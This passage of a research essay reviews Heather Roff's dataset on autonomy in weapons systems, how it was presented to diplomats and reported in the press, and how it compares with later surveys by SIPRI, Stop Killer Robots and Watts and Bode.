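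Roff was also right that broken communications would push designers towards autonomy, though she expected this in expensive stealth aircraft. In Ukraine, jamming has had the same effect on much simpler drones. The defence website War on the Rocks describes how electronic warfare has exposed the weakness of weapons that depend on outside signals such as GPS. Semafor's *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold* describes one solution, in which a person flies the drone remotely and switches it to autonomous mode after identifying a target, so that jamming the operator's signal no longer stops the attack.

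In Roff's terms, that last stage is homing, because the drone directs itself to follow a target that someone else has identified. Homing is the most common function in her dataset and one of the oldest. Armies have put it on a new kind of weapon, which matters a great deal to the people under attack, but homing is not the frontier she described.

The evidence for drones that find their own targets is thinner. Foreign Affairs' *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* reports that the Ukrainian company Saker said its Scout drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale, but a company's statement about its own product is weak evidence of how often this happens. Watts and Bode, in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, warned in 2023 that publicly available information about these munitions could be vague and even contradictory, and that they could not know whether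 armed forces had fielded the automated features they listed. Roff's claim that the technology was common in development is better supported by later evidence. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes weapons now in development that let operators define a set of targets and a "kill box", the area in which the weapon may attack.

Ukraine wants to go further. *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then deputy prime minister, as saying "We strive for full autonomy." In June 2026, Dix wrote in *Autonomous AI warfare* that the world had already "entered a new age of warfare". Two months later, the Carnegie Endowment's study of the US military found that drones were becoming more autonomous but still needed significant involvement from pilots. Both could be right, because a technology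 can advance quickly in one war while spreading slowly through another country's forces.

Roff gave practical reasons for slow adoption in her 2024 interview. Salt, sand and rust damage sensors, and the library of recognition software trained in California may not include objects found in a jungle. A unit far from base, with poor communications, would need someone who could notice a fault, repair the machine and test it again. She doubted that the Pentagon could find enough of these people, since it was already short of qualified staff for its test centres.

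## Who used the dataset, and how does it compare with later surveys?

The clearest documented use of the dataset is by Roff herself, who presented early results to diplomats in March 2016. Journalists then brought it to a wider audience, mostly through a single news story. There is very little evidence that governments or other scholars worked with the data, and later surveys seem not to have built on it.

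### A meeting near Geneva

The ICRC held the March meeting in Versoix, just outside Geneva. Representatives of 20 states and 14 individual experts attended. The states included all five whose weapons Roff had surveyed. Roff spoke in a session on existing weapons, and other speakers covered rocket defences, sentry guns and torpedoes.

Her talk included details that her yes-or-no codes leave out. The TARES loitering munition can fly for four hours with a range of 200 kilometres, and the Hero 30 for half an hour with a range of 40 kilometres. At the time, both needed a person to select and attack targets, but Roff presented them as the kind of weapon that could become autonomous.

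In the discussion, several participants worried that weapons capable of learning would be unpredictable. One argued that a weapon that changed how it functioned would in principle become a new weapon and need a new legal review. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what others said but not who said it. Its published record therefore can't show whether any government changed its position because of Roff's data.

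Roff and Moyes say in the project's slides that they also each addressed the CCW meeting in April that year, that Roff presented at a British defence ministry forum on weapons reviews in October, and that both spoke at an event hosted by Canada in December. Officials clearly heard about the project, but the slides don't show whether she shared the data with them or whether they used it.

### Two papers on human control

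In *Meaningful human control, artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons* (April 2016), Roff and Moyes told CCW delegates what they thought human control over the use of force required. Much of their argument depends on the legal meaning of "attack". Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to take precautions to protect civilians. Roff and Moyes infer that a person must make a legal judgement about each attack at the tactical level, where the fighting happens, so a general's order to destroy air defences across a region would not be enough.

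Roff and Moyes feared that armed forces using autonomous weapons would be tempted to broaden the meaning of "attack". If a commander could call a week of strikes across a province one attack, a single judgement at the start would cover them all. To prevent this, they argued that a weapon must not move from one attack to another unless a person orders it to. They acknowledge that nobody has settled where one attack ends and the next begins. An attack can involve several uses of force against several targets, and it is unclear how far apart these can be in space or time.

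This paper does not mention or use the dataset. It says that much of what people know about current autonomous weapons is "either classified or speculative", although Roff had just surveyed more than 230 weapons from public sources. The data would not have helped much, because none of Roff's fifteen variables records what the paper discusses, such as whether a weapon is predictable or whether someone is accountable for its use.

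Roff wrote the second paper, *Meaningful Human Control or Appropriate Human Judgment?*, for a CCW conference in December. She later summarised it in *Magnifying human confusion*, a Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay prompted by a 2024 conference in Vienna. She argued that "meaningful human control" and the Americans' preferred phrase, "appropriate human judgment", are effectively the same. The US Law of War Manual says that the duties to distinguish civilians and keep harm proportionate apply to people, because a weapon cannot have duties. Meaningful human control is based on the same idea. The remaining question is which tasks a commander may delegate.

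Article 36 emphasised the paper's stricter conclusions. If commanders must make these judgements themselves, the law seriously limits how they can use autonomous weapons. Weapons that learn would be unacceptable, because commanders would struggle to know their likely effects. Article 36 announced the database alongside the paper as part of the same project, but its summary of the paper and Roff's both describe a legal argument that does not depend on the data.

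The data could have helped delegates judge which weapons such limits would affect. Roff had found little sign of learning in deployed weapons, so a rule against it would have affected weapons in development much more than those already in service.

### Can researchers still use the data?

The slides list a chapter by Roff, "An Ontology of Autonomy", as forthcoming in an Oxford University Press book. Searches did not find it in print, but her Oxford lecture has almost the same title and covers similar material. In the lecture, Roff described the dataset as the empirical side of her work and the talk as the conceptual side. Because she took her three groups of abilities from an argument about what autonomy is, not from patterns among the weapons, the dataset illustrates her theory more than it tests it.

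Nobody seems to have published a reanalysis of the data. At least one academic article on targeted killing cites a news story about the survey but not the survey itself.

Searches did not find the dataset on Arizona State's website, so it is unclear whether anyone can still download it. Stop Killer Robots says on its page for the April briefing by Roff and Moyes that the briefing "includes an excel sheet dataset survey", but the copy on Zenodo, a public research archive, is a single PDF with no spreadsheet. Roff calls her work "the first dataset on automation in weapons systems" in her Vienna essay, but later researchers can't check it or build on it unless they can find the file.

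### "Replacing" human decisions

Defense One, a news site that covers the US military, published its story about Roff's report on 26 September 2016. The version in The Fiscal Times opens with the claim that the US military uses AI more often to replace human operators than to help them. According to the article, AI is also replacing, "increasingly, human decision making". Roff was partly responsible for this framing, since she had written that armed forces were developing autonomy to "displace" people, but her data don't support the claim about decision making.

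Homing was the most common function in the dataset, and in the simplest case a person has decided what to attack before the missile starts to follow it. Roff told the ICRC meeting that "detect" may be a better word than "select" for what current weapons do with targets. She also chose yes-or-no codes to avoid arguing about whether a weapon was automatic or autonomous, and saying that AI is replacing human decisions takes a side in that dispute. The opening also attributes the pattern to the US military, although the survey covered five countries.

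The rest of the story was more careful. It said that homing had existed for decades and compared the smartest weapons to insects with dangerous stingers. But the next day, Rosenzweig wrote on the legal site Lawfare that, in practice, the answer to whether AI would replace humans on the battlefield was increasingly "yes". He credited this conclusion to Roff's report, but the passage he quoted came from Defense One's opening paragraphs.

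Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here* also drew on Defense One, but it treated the replacement of human decisions as a question. It pointed out that whether lethal robots already exist depends on the definition, since a landmine is both autonomous and lethal.

Its most vivid example is Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a Buk missile brought down over Ukraine in 2014. The article suggests that the launcher's operator may have mistaken the airliner for a military transport, and adds that the Buk's targeting system is better at finding aircraft than at telling one kind from another. The case shows that a missile can home in on a target without recognising what it is, though in this account a person made the first mistake.

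The MH17 passage follows the words "Roff writes," but the journalist, Kelsey Atherton, probably wrote it. A quotation from Roff seems to be missing from the online article at that point. Another seems to be missing before a later passage about robots scanning a battlefield, so neither passage is safe to quote as Roff's.

### SIPRI's larger survey

SIPRI, whose rankings Roff had used to choose countries and companies, published its own survey in November 2017. By April 2017, it had data on 381 systems from twelve countries: Roff's five, plus Britain, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. That is about a hundred more systems than Roff found, but SIPRI's total includes unarmed military robots. SIPRI says its coverage was not comprehensive.

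Like Roff, SIPRI looked at individual functions rather than labelling whole weapons as autonomous or not. It grouped them into mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability (how systems work with one another) and health management (how a system monitors its own condition). Mobility and targeting resemble Roff's self-mobility and self-direction indices. No group matches her self-determination index, though one capability she counted in it, sharing communications, would fit under interoperability.

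Both surveys trace automatic target recognition to about the 1970s, and both found that machine learning was not yet an established part of weapons. In both, people set the limits within which a weapon searches for targets. Roff's codes could not capture how well target recognition works, but SIPRI found that it quickly gets worse in bad weather and cluttered surroundings.

SIPRI calls its data collection original and does not mention Roff in its acknowledgements or methods section. Its researchers may still have known about her work, because two of the study's three peer reviewers, Martin Hagström and Ludovic Righetti, had also spoken at the Versoix meeting. If the surveys were independent, their agreement is reassuring, but both relied heavily on public information, so they may share some errors.

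SIPRI and Roff appear to disagree about offensive weapons. SIPRI concludes that loitering weapons are the only offensive type known to find and attack targets autonomously. Roff told the Versoix meeting that some anti-ship missiles can identify several ships and choose among them. Another speaker there described the MU90, a torpedo that uses its own sensors after launch to find and attack a submarine.

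The disagreement is probably about classification. SIPRI treats guided munitions as a separate category, presumably because a person is supposed to have chosen the target before launch. Whether a person has chosen an anti-ship missile's target depends on what "select" means, and the US definition has the same ambiguity.

SIPRI found that weapons able to find and attack targets by themselves were mostly defensive, while Roff's dataset contained many long-range missiles. Classification also helps explain this difference. SIPRI included only what it calls a "non-representative sample" of guided munitions. Neither survey can show what share of the world's weapons are autonomous.

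### Narrower surveys

Later researchers tended to study fewer weapons in more detail. In 2021, Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* described ten weapons, chosen to show how varied such systems had become. Older weapons that used sensors to find targets were mostly defensive. They often stayed in one place near their operators and could attack only a fixed set of target types. Newer ones could cover larger areas for longer and might recognise more complex types of target.

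Ten chosen examples can't show how common these changes are, especially when the group that chose them is campaigning for new law. But the review does identify a problem with Roff's rule of surveying the five largest exporters, which would miss more of the field each year. According to Stop Killer Robots, the United States, western Europe, South Korea and Israel used to lead the field, but producers in China, Russia, Turkey and eastern Europe had become more prominent. The group also found that nearly every country with a substantial ability to develop weapons was adding autonomous functions.

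*Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) covers 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states had operated. It lists each system's range, targets, upgrades and automated features, with links to sources. Watts and Bode wrote "No Data Available" where they could find nothing, so readers can distinguish missing information from the absence of a feature. They also asked readers to report errors. The catalogue is still free to download, but as a PDF it is harder to analyse than a spreadsheet.

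| Survey | Size | Coverage | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roff | 256 or 284 weapons | Five leading exporters | Fifteen key variables, combined into three scores |
| SIPRI | 381 systems, some unarmed | Twelve countries | Functions in five areas |
| Stop Killer Robots | 10 weapons | Examples chosen for variety | Features relevant to the debate on autonomy |
| Watts and Bode | 28 air defence systems | Systems operated by at least 60 states | Targets, range, upgrades and automated features |

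### What a count of weapons misses

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) divides targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing how to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the results. An autonomous weapon works only in the third phase. Decision support software can work in several, and can influence an attack long before anyone fires a weapon, for example by sorting intelligence, predicting enemy movements or recommending what to do.

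If software identifies a house as an enemy command post, an officer approves the strike after ten seconds, and an aircraft drops an unguided bomb, Roff's indices would give the bomb a score close to zero. If officers instead spend a day checking that a building is a radar station and then fire a homing missile at it, the missile would score higher, even though people had much more control over the second attack.

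There is still a good reason to treat autonomous weapons separately. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can attack without further human input, whereas the same mistake by decision support software causes harm only if people act on it. But Blanchard and Bruun warn that people may rely on the software so heavily that they passively approve its recommendations, and that the distinction between the two kinds of system can become unclear in practice. Reports of decision support software in Gaza and Ukraine have made policymakers pay more attention to it.

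Even without this software, it can be hard to say where a weapon begins and ends. At Versoix, Brian Hall of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff described the Counter Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system as a "system of systems" that combines a gun with equipment for detection, warning and command. According to the ICRC's account of the session, the system's computer constantly receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out where the gun may fire. Someone who coded only the gun would miss one of the main protections for civilian aircraft.

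Roff makes a similar point in her Vienna essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. She imagines a combat aircraft that flies to an area, assesses the threats, selects a missile, fires it and returns home. She argues that the autonomous weapon is the whole system, including its sensors, software and communications, rather than the missile. Her dataset has a separate entry for each weapon, so it could give the missile a low score without showing that the aircraft had chosen to fire it.

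A survey could instead cover types of attack and record which person or machine performs each step. Researchers would then need to know the procedures armed forces follow as well as the equipment they own, and that information is hard to get. Watts and Bode warned that even their descriptions of what air defence systems can do came with uncertainty about the rules for using them.
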